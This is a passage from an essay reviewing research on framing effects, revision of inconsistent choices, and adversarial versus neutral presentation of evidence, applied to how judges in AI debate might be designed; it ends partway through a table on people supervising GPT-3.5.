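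Listing advantages and disadvantages also does not ensure that people restate the figures. Someone who reads that 90 of 100 patients survive surgery might write that most patients survive and that recovery is painful, without mentioning the ten who die. A stricter instruction would ask directly for the number of deaths, but neither of the two experiments with lists tested one.

### Reading both descriptions at once

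An organiser can give people both descriptions of a problem instead of relying on them to restate it. Bernstein, Chapman and Elstein tested a similar approach in 1999 with a drug that extended life but had to be combined with one of two others that shortened it. One group read the added drug's effects separately, another read the combined result, and a third read both before choosing. Reading both reduced the framing effect.

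Peng, He and colleagues (2013), in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, gave first-year medical students in China a choice between surgery and radiation, described in terms of survival, deaths or both. The students rated their preference from 1 (certainly radiation) to 6 (certainly surgery). When they were advising a patient, the average rating was 3.41 for students who read about survival, 2.16 for those who read about deaths and 3.03 for those who read both. The group that read both was closer to the survival group than to the deaths group. When students chose for themselves, the frame had no significant effect.

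Two other studies found the same pattern. Peng and colleagues describe an experiment by Armstrong and others in which people who saw only curves of deaths over time were less likely to want preventive surgery than people who saw survival curves or both. The review *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* includes a study of a more toxic but more effective treatment. People found it less desirable when they read only the negative description than when they read the positive one or a mixture.

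In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the mortality figures were harder to compare than the survival figures. The survival version and the version with both descriptions gave the number of patients alive after five years, 40 after surgery and 20 after radiation. The mortality version listed 50 deaths in surgery and 10 later deaths among the survivors, so readers had to add the two numbers before they could compare the total with the 80 deaths after radiation. Some of the difference in people's choices may come from readers skipping this arithmetic. That is a simpler explanation than the idea that survival figures lead people to the right choice and mortality figures mislead them. A fair restatement has to give each side's figures in an equally usable form.

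### When opposing speakers choose opposing frames

In a debate, an opponent may supply the missing description. Political scientists have studied this as competing frames, though they often use "frame" more broadly to mean the consideration a speaker emphasises. For example, free speech and public safety are competing frames for a hate group's rally, but they are not two descriptions of the same fact.

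Sniderman and Theriault (2004) asked people about such a rally and about government spending on the poor. People who heard one frame tended to move towards it, while those who heard both were more likely to take the side that fitted their general political principles. This suggests that hearing both frames lets people apply the values they already have instead of following whichever speaker they happened to hear. That is an improvement, although it does not show that those values are right.

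Druckman's experiments from the same year are closer to the disease problem, because they used descriptions that really were equivalent. Some people read a problem in one frame and then in the opposite frame before they answered. Others discussed it in groups whose members had read different frames. Both procedures reduced the framing effect and often eliminated it. Discussion alone is less promising, because a group whose members all start from the same description can elaborate on it together. Milch (2008) found that groups showed about the same framing effect as individuals in a risky choice.

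Opposing frames do not always cancel out. Chong and Druckman (2007) first measured how persuasive people found various frames, then presented them in different combinations. Two strong frames on opposite sides roughly offset each other. When a strong frame was paired with a weak one, the strong one had more influence on opinion, and repeating the weak one made little difference. Strength here means how persuasive people find a frame, so a misleading frame can be stronger than an accurate one.

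The timing of opposing frames also matters. In experiments that Chong and Druckman published in 2010, opposing frames tended to cancel each other out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated them, the later frame usually had more influence because the effect of the first had faded. But people who formed an opinion as soon as they heard the first frame tended to keep that opinion.

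A debate that finishes in one sitting avoids the long delay, but it doesn't ensure that the two frames are equally strong, or even that both are used. If the organisers ask, "Which programme saves more people?", both debaters may argue in terms of lives saved because the question is worded that way. The judge would then hear both cases in the same frame. A debater whose side benefits from the other frame has a reason to introduce it, if they notice it is missing.

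### A frame switch for language models

In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) instruct language models to rethink a question in the opposite frame. They use "frame" to mean the positive or negative wording of a question about a social stereotype. For example, the stereotype that men are more rational than women also appears as the claim that women are more emotional than men.

Lim and colleagues' main test was the BBQ benchmark, in which each question describes a short scenario about two people and asks which of them fits some description. They used only the scenarios that leave out the information needed to answer, so the correct answer is always "Unknown". A bias score of zero means that the model's mistakes do not lean towards or against the stereotype. They define framing disparity as the bias score on positively worded questions minus the score on negatively worded ones.

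The experiment covered eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On average, bias was about twice as large under negative wording. In questions about disability, LLaMA-3.2-3B scored −13 under positive wording and +28 under negative wording. A test that pooled both wordings would give an average of about 7, making the model look nearly fair despite the 41-point gap between them. On a different benchmark, which measures how often a model gives a harmful response, all eight did worse under positive wording. A designer therefore can't correct for framing by assuming that negative wording always produces worse results.

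In DeFrame, the model answers a question, considers the same question in the opposite wording, writes guidelines for a fair answer, and then revises its first answer. On BBQ, this method reduced framing disparity by 92 percent and the bias score by 93 percent on average across the eight models. Other prompting methods often reduced average bias without closing the gap between wordings, and some widened it.

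These are large improvements, but they don't show that the models weighed two descriptions and reached a better judgment. When the right answer is always "Unknown", a model can reduce both its bias and its disparity just by picking someone less often. The guidelines may also have encouraged that answer, since they told the model to be fair as well as to look at the other wording. Lim and colleagues found that each added step improved consistency, so the switch probably doesn't account for the whole effect. A debate judge has to pick a side, and a moral question has no safe answer like "Unknown".

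### When people disagree about whether two descriptions match

Another difficulty is that different answers to the two questions about men and women can be consistent. Someone could believe that women are more emotional than men and deny that men are more rational, because a person can be both emotional and rational.

Frisch distinguishes true framing effects, in which people respond to irrelevant differences, from pseudo framing effects, in which the versions differ in a way people may reasonably care about. The effect in one of LeBoeuf and Shafir's problems may be a pseudo framing effect. Of the students who imagined losing a $20 bill on the way to the theatre, 83 percent would still buy a $20 ticket. Only 63 percent would buy another after losing a ticket worth $20. The financial loss is the same, but some people may feel that the second ticket makes the play cost $40.

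Even the disease problem is disputed. David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, which makes the sure programme better than one that saves exactly 200. In his experiments, the framing effect disappeared when the wording made clear that the numbers were exact. However, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson had already found a large effect even with the word "exactly" added. Wording can also carry information, since a doctor who talks about survival may be hinting that the outlook is good. A debater's wording is a much weaker hint, because debaters choose whatever words will help them win.

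These disputes are mostly about what the words mean, and an organiser can often settle them by adding a number. Disputes over moral descriptions are harder to settle. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a doctor may switch off a ventilator at a patient's request, and one describes this as letting the patient die while the other describes it as killing the patient. Anyone who instructs the judge to replace "letting die" with "killing" assumes that the two are morally the same, which may be what the debaters disagree about.

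Philosophers have argued for decades about whether killing is worse than letting die. In 1975, James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with a man who plans to do the same, finds the boy already drowning in the bath, and watches him die. Rachels thought the second man behaved just as badly, and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. His opponents reply that the difference can still matter in other cases, even if the wickedness of both men hides it in this one. Someone who refuses to kill one patient and use his organs to save five others usually relies on such a difference, because refusing means letting the five die.

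The standard of invariance depends on whether people, on reflection, see the two descriptions as the same problem. Reflective people disagree about that here, so the standard does not resolve the dispute. Suppose 70 of 100 judges approve when the description says that the doctor lets the patient die, but only 40 approve when it says that the doctor kills the patient, a frame gap of 30 points. If at least 30 of the judges sincerely believe that killing is worse and that switching off the ventilator could count as either killing or letting die, the gap may reflect that belief and the information they took from the wording. In that case, a remedy that closed the gap would change their moral view without giving them an argument.

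The organisers could instead restate only what both debaters accept. They might say that the patient asked for the ventilator to be switched off, that the doctor did so, that the patient died within an hour, and that the patient would otherwise have lived for several months. The debaters can then argue about whether this is killing and whether it matters. They may still disagree about the facts. One side may want to include that the doctor intended the death, while the other may say the doctor intended only to respect the patient's wishes.

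## What people do when shown that their own choices conflict

Another approach is to let people answer both versions of a question, show them their two answers side by side, and ask whether they want to change either one. The answer they settle on seems to deserve more weight than their original two, because they chose it after seeing both versions and learning that their answers conflicted. Most of the experiments use gambles, because theories of rational choice specify exactly which choices between gambles conflict.

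### Savage's second thoughts

In 1952, the economist Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage two hypothetical choices, one between A and B and one between C and D. The table shows a common version, in which the prize depends on which of 100 tickets is drawn.

| Tickets | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | Nothing | $1 million | Nothing |
| 2–11 | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million |
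| 12–100 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Many people choose A and D, as Savage did at first. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. On tickets 1 to 11, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. Savage's own theory included the sure-thing principle, which holds that tickets paying the same either way should not affect the choice, so anyone who picks A should also pick C. When he noticed the conflict, he switched from D to C and wrote that he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original choices were reasonable. Someone who picks B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain million, while someone who picks D would probably have won nothing with C either.

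In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would react as Savage had. They gave 29 people similar choices. Each person then read an argument against the position they had taken, Savage's if they had broken the principle and Allais's if they had followed it. When they chose again, breaking the principle was still the most common pattern. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, describe a second experiment in which people read both arguments before choosing. The participants rated the argument against the principle as more convincing, yet most followed the principle in the Allais problem.

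Researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the first experiment with 147 people and real money. Of the 60 who had broken the principle, 32 followed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had followed it, 33 broke it after reading Allais's, so the total number breaking it went from 60 to 61. If the researchers had shown everyone only Savage's argument, they might have concluded that people correct their mistakes once someone explains them, while showing only Allais's would have suggested the opposite.

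Before reading the arguments, these people had broken the principle about equally often in the direction Allais defended and in the reverse direction, which nobody defends. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations were in Allais's direction. The arguments seem to have removed some real mistakes while persuading other people to break the principle on purpose, so people were not simply obeying whatever they read.

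### The pressure to please the experimenter

In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon found more support for the rules of rational choice. He asked business executives to make a set of choices and read arguments for and against five rules. He then discussed the rules with them for about half an hour and let them revise their choices. Most of their choices followed the rules, either from the start or after the discussion.

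Later researchers worried that MacCrimmon might have steered the executives without meaning to. People in an experiment often try to do what they think the experimenter wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Slovic and Tversky recognised that explaining a rule more carefully helps people understand it, but also makes it more obvious that the experimenter might want them to follow it. Adding an argument against the rule creates pressure in the other direction, but nobody knows whether the two pressures are equal.

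Keith Stanovich and Richard West (1999) tested the effect of arguments on a wider range of reasoning problems. Students answered, read arguments for and against the standard answer, and answered again. On several problems, more students moved towards the standard answer than away from it, but on others, including some about statistical base rates, there was no clear shift towards it. Stanovich and West suggested that a standard gains support if people accept it more readily as they understand it better. Such acceptance is reasonable evidence for the standard, though people who understand a problem well may also be better at guessing which answer a textbook would give.

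### One retirement plan in several frames

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball avoided giving arguments. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about how much money they would have available to spend each year in retirement, and 237 returned two to four weeks later for a second session. The students made 37 choices in seven frames, all based on the same few investment plans.

For example, one plan offered an even chance of either $150,000 a year or another even chance, of $108,000 or $52,000. A riskier plan replaced the $150,000 with an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. In one frame, students saw these chances in two steps. In another, they saw only the final probabilities, which for the first plan were 50 percent for $150,000, 25 percent for $108,000 and 25 percent for $52,000. Students chose one of the two plans 25 percent of the time in the two-step frame and 43 percent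 when they saw only the final probabilities, a frame gap of 18 points.

A computer then showed the students pairs of their own choices that conflicted and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. Students who thought the choices should match could take either option in both, change their minds and keep both choices as they were, or reverse both. Students also saw many pairs that already matched, as a check on how often the question alone would make them change a choice.

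Students resolved 46 percent of the conflicts the computer showed them, but changed matching choices in only 1.9 percent of cases. By the end of the second session, conflicts between frames had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 percent of the possible number. Circular preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, fell from 38.1 to 5.3 percent.

One kind of conflict occurred at a rate of about 14 percent at both the beginning and the end. In these cases, students' choices in midlife depended on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment. They may have cared about what they had given up, as Allais thought people reasonably could.

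The matching pairs are a weaker control than they seem, because a student who sees two identical answers has nothing to fix. Keeping those answers does not show that the student would resist a hint to change. For conflicting pairs, the screen read "In one question you chose" one option, "but in another question you chose" the other. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that "but" suggests a mistake and recommend "and" for future experiments. They also gave each plan the same label in every frame, and students may have been able to tell from this which answers were supposed to match.

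When students revised their choices, they moved slightly towards riskier plans. Yet in a statistical model that separated attitudes to risk from random errors, average risk aversion did not clearly change, while the variance of the errors fell by about 70 percent. Both results can be true, because making fewer mistakes can change a student's choices without changing their attitude to risk. Suppose a student prefers the riskier plan but picks the safer one by mistake three times in ten. If mistakes fall to one in ten, the student picks the riskier plan nine times in ten instead of seven. Benjamin and colleagues point out that this explanation depends on the model being right.

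They also checked whether students tended to revise towards their answers in one particular frame, perhaps a simpler one, and found no such frame. An organiser therefore cannot skip the procedure and rely on a single wording to show what people would choose on reflection.

### Choosing the rule before the gamble

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 students, before any conflict arose, which rules they wanted to follow. The rules included transitivity, under which someone who chooses A over B and B over C must choose A over C. Students could have their choices made according to a rule or choose for themselves, and either decision could determine their payment. On average, about 85 percent of students selected each of the six standard rules.

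Some students might select any rule an experimenter offers, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule. For example, under the opposite of transitivity, someone who chose A over B and B over C would choose C over A. Only about 11 percent of students selected each opposite rule.

The students then chose between gambles. Those who had selected a standard rule broke it in 30 percent of cases, and those who had not selected it broke it in 24 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Wanting to follow a rule evidently did not help students follow it. Whenever students broke a rule they had selected, they saw the rule beside their choices and could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or do nothing.

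| Response | Standard rules (468 violations) | Opposite rules (124 violations) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Gave up the rule and kept the choices | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict | 37% | 33% |
| Made other changes | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 percent as mistakes that students recognised and corrected. But students also changed their choices in 20 percent of cases to fit rules that make little sense. This suggests that some of the 47 percent reflects a willingness to follow whatever rule they were shown.

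The results also varied a lot between rules. Students changed their choices in 78 percent of cases for the rule that removing a rejected option should not change which of the others one prefers, but in only 34 percent for independence, a close relative of Savage's principle. The most popular rule, selected by 90 percent of students, was dominance, which says to take a gamble that offers a better chance of doing well at every level of prize. Yet students changed their choices in only 29 percent of the cases where they broke it.

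In a follow-up online experiment with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck focused on independence and its opposite. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31 percent of violations, and changed them to fit the opposite rule in 31 percent as well. People who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to give it up (36 against 17 percent). People who scored above average did each about equally often. This does not fit well with the idea that people who think more carefully are more willing to accept independence.

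### Two re-examinations

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the student data with methods that allowed for the same person appearing many times. Students changed their choices significantly more often for the standard rule than for its opposite in only two of the six cases: transitivity and the rule about removing a rejected option. In some of the other cases, very few students had selected the opposite rule, so the comparison had little chance of finding a difference.

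The same researchers then tested the rule about removing an option on 451 people online. This time 78 percent selected the rule, but 51 percent selected its opposite, so selecting a rule was much weaker evidence that someone believed in it. People who broke a rule they had selected usually did not change their choices to follow it. On average, they did so for 21 percent of their violations of the standard rule and 7 percent of their violations of the opposite, a statistically clear difference.

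Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, left out the opposite rules because they suspected these had made the standard ones look better by comparison. They also used gambles in which a person might have a reason to break the rule. In one pair, both gambles paid €30 on 20 tickets, but the first paid €9 on 42 tickets and the second paid €9 on only 38. The first is better by the dominance rule. But it paid nothing on the 20 tickets where the second paid €30, so someone who wanted to avoid regret might prefer the second.

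In this experiment, 237 people considered four rules and could revise everything, whether or not their choices conflicted with a rule they had selected. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and changing the choices to fit it. They counted it as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70 percent of the 240 cases that fitted either description were intentional.

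This method makes intentional violations easier to find than mistakes, because a person had to change an answer to count as having made a mistake. Someone who rejected a rule at the start, broke it and then changed nothing counted as breaking it intentionally, even if they were only tired or had stopped paying attention. From the rates that Herweg and colleagues report, about 143 cases began with someone rejecting a rule and breaking it, so inaction could account for most of the 167 intentional violations. Nielsen and Rehbeck's method had the opposite problem. It offered revisions only to people who had selected the rule, so it left out anyone who had rejected the rule from the start and meant to break it.

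### Whether the revised choice is the person's real view

If a person accepts that two of their choices should be consistent, a conflict between them shows that at least one should change, but not which one. If revising the choices reveals a view the person already held, the revised answer should not depend on which choice came first or who pointed out the conflict, and the person should give the same answer later.

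The evidence on order effects is discouraging, at least for moral questions. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers moral dilemmas in different orders. In one, a person can save five people by switching a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man to his death. Philosophers who considered pushing first were more likely to judge the two actions alike. The order also affected which general moral principles they accepted afterwards. A person's verdicts and principles can therefore be consistent with each other and still depend on which case came first.

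In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told some philosophers to take time before answering and consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects of order or framing. But the researchers did not, in either study, show philosophers that their own answers conflicted and invite them to revise, and doing so might work better.

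Benjamin and colleagues showed students their conflicting answers and randomly chose which of the two appeared at the top of the screen. Randomizing the position stops it from favouring one frame on average, but the position could still have influenced how a particular student resolved a conflict.

Who points out the conflict matters too. In the Osnabrück experiment, whether a person read Savage's argument or Allais's could determine whether they adopted the principle or abandoned it. A debater would have reason to exploit this. Suppose a judge has said that a doctor may withhold a ventilator at a patient's request but may not switch one off. A debater who wants to permit switching it off can call the first verdict obviously right and ask the judge to change the second. An opponent can do the reverse, and either change would make the judge consistent.

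Revisions may not last, either. In the retirement experiment, the average number of circular rankings per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1 during the first session. It was back up to 0.8 when the students returned a few weeks later, although most of them faced new amounts of money the second time. By the end of the second session it had fallen to 0.2.

Students' initial choices matched across the two sessions 68.1 percent of the time, and their final choices matched 72.2 percent. Among those who saw the same amounts in both sessions, the figures were 72.5 and 77.7 percent. Revising therefore made their answers a little more stable, which is some evidence that they were moving towards views they really held. But even the students who saw the same amounts gave a different final answer to more than a fifth of the questions in the second session, so people can remove nearly all the conflicts within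 a session without having settled views.

The students' explanations also suggest two different processes. When they revised conflicting choices, they said in 46 percent of cases that their original choice had been a mistake, and in another 38 percent that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the rule, but the second could equally mean that the procedure had created a preference, and a different procedure might have created another one.

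### Learning from people who never switch

Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck (2020) proposed a way to learn about preferences without asking people to revise their choices. They rely on people who would make the same choice in every frame, since the wording can't have determined what those people chose. An experimenter who shows each person only one frame can't identify these people, but can estimate how many of them favor each option.

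In the disease problem, 72 percent of Tversky and Kahneman's students chose the sure programme when they read about lives saved, and 22 percent did when they read about deaths. If the wording about lives saved never pushes anyone towards the gamble, the 22 percent who chose the sure programme despite reading about deaths would have chosen it under either wording, and the 28 percent who chose the gamble despite reading about lives saved would always have chosen the gamble. On that assumption, the other 50 percent would switch depending on the wording.

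*share of consistent people who prefer the sure programme = 22 ÷ (22 + 28) = 44 percent*

This figure depends on four assumptions. The two groups of students must be alike, which random assignment can ensure. The wording must not change what anyone has reason to prefer. People who choose consistently must be choosing what they really prefer, and the wording must not lead anyone to switch in the unexpected direction.

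That last assumption is not strictly true. When LeBoeuf and Shafir gave the same students both versions of two framing problems, 7 percent switched in the unexpected direction. If 7 percent of Tversky and Kahneman's students would have done the same, only 15 percent would always choose the sure programme and 21 percent would always choose the gamble. Among these consistent students, 15 ÷ 36, or about 42 percent, would prefer the sure programme. The error hardly matters here, but it could matter more where the two wordings produce similar answers.

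The other assumptions are harder to check. A person who always takes the safer-looking option without reading further is consistent, but their choices are weak evidence of how they value lives. Someone who approves of switching off a ventilator when it is described as "letting die" but not when it is described as "killing" may have a settled moral view, yet the method would classify them as having none.

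The 44 percent also describes only half of the students. To extend it to the other half, a researcher has to assume that people who switch have the same underlying preferences as similar people who don't. Goldin and Reck discuss ways to make this assumption more plausible, such as comparing people with the same observable characteristics. The assumption could still be wrong if, for example, people who favour the gamble hold their view more firmly and so are swayed by the wording less often. Without an assumption of this kind, the share of all students who prefer the sure programme could be from 22 to 72 percent.

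### People who stay inconsistent

People keep conflicting answers for different reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. In the retirement experiment, students who left a conflict unresolved said in 57 percent of cases that the two situations differed enough to justify different choices. An organiser should ask these people what the difference is, because they may have noticed something that the organiser wrongly treated as irrelevant. In another 25 percent, students said that some of the options were equally good. This kind of conflict is harmless, since they would be content with either answer.

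Others may leave conflicts unresolved because they are tired. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a version of their experiment in which students had to pay a dollar to choose without a rule, and so selected more rules and had more conflicts to review. These students left 33 percent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 percent at the last. It would be better to ask such people again on another day, with fewer questions, than to record them as rejecting the rule.

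Some people will understand both descriptions, accept that they match, and still feel torn. Pressing them to choose consistently would remove the conflict from the record, but their answer might depend on who pressed them. When a group is deciding, organisers could leave out everyone whose choice switches with the wording, which would give the sure programme 44 percent in the disease problem. They could instead count each person who switches as half a vote for each side, much as counterbalancing does, which would give it 47 percent. Both figures suggest a narrow majority for the gamble, even though half of the group would choose whichever programme the wording favoured. If the organisers have to act on the result, they should report that half alongside the 22 percent who always choose the sure programme and the 28 percent who never do.

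## Counterarguments from oneself and from an opponent

When two of a person's judgments conflict, whoever points out the conflict can influence how that person resolves it. In a debate, an opponent who wants to win points it out. Judges told to consider the opposite have to find the objections themselves. The two methods may produce different counterarguments, and people may take an objection more or less seriously depending on where it came from.

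### One presenter or two

John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind (1972) tested whether people rely less on their expectations when they hear two opposed advocates. College students had to decide whether a man who used force in a tavern fight had acted in lawful self-defence. They heard 50 short factual statements, half suggesting that the force was justified and half that it was not.

Diamond and Zeisel (1977) describe the design in a review of Thibaut and Walker's later book. The researchers first led half the students to expect guilt by reading them a series of cases in which similar actions had mostly been unlawful. Some students then heard all 50 statements from one presenter, while others heard the incriminating statements from a prosecutor and the favourable ones from a defence lawyer. The researchers also varied which half of the statements came first, the incriminating or the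 favourable.

Students who expected guilt found the defendant guilty significantly more often when they heard one presenter than when they heard two. The number of presenters made no significant difference to the verdicts of students with no prior expectation. Having two advocates did not remove the order effect, since whichever half came last had more influence.

The expectation of guilt made the most difference halfway through, when students had heard only the incriminating statements. The students with two advocates had not yet heard from the defence, but they already resisted the expectation better than students with a single presenter. Counterarguments cannot explain this, and both groups eventually heard the same 50 statements. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what an advocate says because they expect it to be one-sided, but assume that a single presenter is balanced.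 If so, the experiment shows the benefit of knowing that a speaker is partisan, rather than the benefit of hearing a reply.

The legal scholar Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), accepted the result but denied that the experiment compared two ways of presenting evidence. The students heard no witnesses and had no reason to doubt the statements, so the experiment was more like closing arguments. The students also only listened, whereas the judge in a continental European trial questions the witnesses. Diamond and Zeisel add that lawyers oppose each other in European courts too, so the real systems differ less than the experimental ones.

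These objections matter less for AI debate, where the judge usually just listens to two prepared cases. Two of Damaska's other points matter more: the case had no correct verdict, so the students who followed their expectation may have been right, and the evidence was evenly balanced, which leaves the most room for an expectation to decide the outcome. Damaska proposed filming a staged crime, having lawyers or a judge question people who had watched the film, and comparing the court's findings with what the film showed.

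### What opposing advocates pass on

*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) examined which facts advocates choose to present. In the study, 104 law students played lawyers in a similar case. They spent points to buy facts, then decided which to pass to the judge. Those playing partisan lawyers would earn more if their client won, while those playing neutral lawyers had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision.

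Partisan lawyers passed on almost no facts that hurt their client, while neutral lawyers passed on favourable and unfavourable facts in roughly the proportions they had found. The table gives the approximate share of facts reaching the judge that favoured the client.

| Lawyers | Half of the facts found favour the client | A quarter of the facts found favour the client |
|---|---|---|
| Both neutral | 50% | 25% |
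| Client's lawyer partisan, the other neutral | 60% | 33% |
| Both partisan | 50% | 36% |

When both lawyers were partisan, an uneven case looked more even because the lawyer with the weaker side bought more facts. These lawyers bought 27.5 facts on average when only a quarter of the facts favoured their client, and 17 when three quarters did. If each lawyer passed on only the favourable facts, the weaker side would present about 7 and the stronger side about 13. That would give the weaker side about 35 percent of the facts presented, close to the 36 percent in the table.

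Lind and colleagues point out that when the lawyer with the weaker case searches harder, the extra evidence can correct a misleading first sample. If the first sample was accurate, however, the extra evidence makes the better case look weaker than it is. A judge who sees only the presented facts cannot tell whether the first sample was misleading or accurate. Two partisan lawyers also did not give the judge significantly more distinct facts in total. In an AI debate, the debater with the weaker answer has the same reason to search harder, and it can search much longer than a law student.

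### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested whether people on opposite sides of a lawsuit can correct their own bias. In each of 49 pairs of business students, one student was the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both read the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident. Each student predicted how much a judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, with legal fees rising every five minutes.

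Before making their predictions, students in 23 of the pairs read that litigants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling. These students also listed the weaknesses in their own case.

| | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's, on average | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

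All the students had read the same evidence, including the testimony that hurt their side, so having the counterarguments available was evidently not enough. Warning people about the bias had not been enough either. In earlier research by the same group, litigants who learned about the bias expected their opponent to show it but seemed to think they were immune. Writing the objections down probably reduced the bias, but the instruction also told plaintiffs to expect a lower award and defendants a higher one, so some students may simply have adjusted their predictions in that direction.

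Babcock and colleagues conclude that the students who made lists showed no self-serving bias. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was too imprecise to establish that, since its standard error was about $6,100 and the true gap could be as high as about $16,600. The gap also measures only how closely the two sides agreed. The judge had awarded $30,560, so two litigants who both predicted $60,000 would have had no gap despite being badly wrong.

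Later studies of lawyers and judges are less encouraging. In *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) found that law students favoured their assigned side after 40 minutes or less with a case, and that a simple intervention did not prevent this. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) asked 239 professional and 372 lay judges in Sweden how much an eyewitness's previous conviction mattered for his credibility. Giving reasons for and against helped the professional judges slightly and the lay judges not at all, though both groups had little bias to correct in the first place.

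These results apply only partly to a debate judge, who has no client. In the earlier research by Babcock's group, people who learned their side only after reading the case showed no self-serving bias. But the jurors in Carlson and Russo's mock trials began to favour one side without being assigned one, and a judge who does the same may have as much trouble as a litigant seeing the weaknesses in that side's case.

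### Mistaking one's own reasons for someone else's

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson and colleagues, 2016) showed how easily people accept their own reasons. Participants answered logic problems and explained their answers. In one problem, they had to say what follows about the fruit in a shop if none of its apples are organic. Some people conclude that none of the fruit is organic, but it follows only that some of it is not.

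Participants then judged answers and arguments attributed to other people. In one case, the argument was secretly the participant's own. More than half of those who did not notice the switch rejected the argument. They rejected it more often when their original answer had been wrong, so hostility to a stranger does not fully explain the rejections. They could find the mistake but had not looked for it in their own reasoning.

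That figure excludes the people who noticed the switch. They may have thought harder about the problem initially, so the figure probably overstates how often people in general would reject their own reasons.

The experiment is usually described as being about arguments for one's own view, but people could be just as lenient toward objections they write themselves. A judge who writes a poor objection to side A may accept it without checking, and so move away from a sound verdict. The judge would examine the same objection more strictly if it came from a debater. Bad objections would therefore influence the judge less when an opponent makes them, which is an advantage as long as the judge does not also dismiss good ones because of who made them.

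### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

An organisation can also give someone the job of objecting. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's plan than when they had only the expert's advice. The evidence was weaker for having someone defend a complete alternative plan, which is closer to what the second speaker in a debate does.

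In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared assigned critics with people who really disagreed. Sincere dissent led people to think of more and better solutions than any of the three versions of the devil's advocate tested. This may be because people can treat a devil's advocate's objections as a performance, whereas a colleague's sincere disagreement gives them reason to wonder whether they are wrong. The study measured solutions, so it does not show that sincere dissent leads to more accurate verdicts.

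The two findings are compatible, because an assigned critic can be better than no critic and worse than a sincere one. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that playing an adversarial role shifts a person's own view of the case towards that role, and Spamann's law students shifted in less than an hour. A human devil's advocate may therefore come to believe the criticism, though perhaps only because they were assigned to make it.

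The organisers of most AI debates assign the sides, and a judge who knows this has reason to treat both speakers as devil's advocates. The organisers could instead let each debater choose its answer, but then both may choose the same one, leaving nobody to object. They could also hide how the sides were chosen, but that would remove the scepticism that seems to have helped the students who heard two advocates in the tavern case.

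### What each source can supply

Judges who look for their own objections know which parts of an argument they found doubtful, and have no reason to hide an objection from themselves. But their objections are limited by what they know. A judge with no medical training will not think of a drug interaction, however sincerely they consider the opposite. Asking for a longer list does not supply the missing knowledge and can backfire, as it did for people who struggled to think of ten ways a historical event could have turned out differently.

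An expert opponent can supply the drug interaction, or the missing half of a frame, such as the number of deaths when the first speaker has mentioned only the number of survivors. The opponent will not volunteer facts that answer its own objection, but the first speaker has every reason to supply them.

An opponent's objections are most useful where the judge lacks knowledge, but they may leave out facts that hurt both sides. Damaska observes that opposing lawyers may share an interest in keeping relevant information from the court. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a hospital should give its last ventilator to the younger of two patients or to the one who arrived first, and a nearby hospital has a spare. Neither debater gains by mentioning the spare, because it would make both answers look worse. A judge who knows nothing about medicine might still ask whether the patients really have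 to compete. The judge's own objections are most useful in cases like this, where both debaters omit the same fact.

### When people can ask the model

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing arguments for both possible answers to a question helps people supervise a language model. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions. All of them could talk to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and half also saw the model's arguments for each answer.

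| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People who could consult the model | 69% |
| People who could consult the model and saw arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

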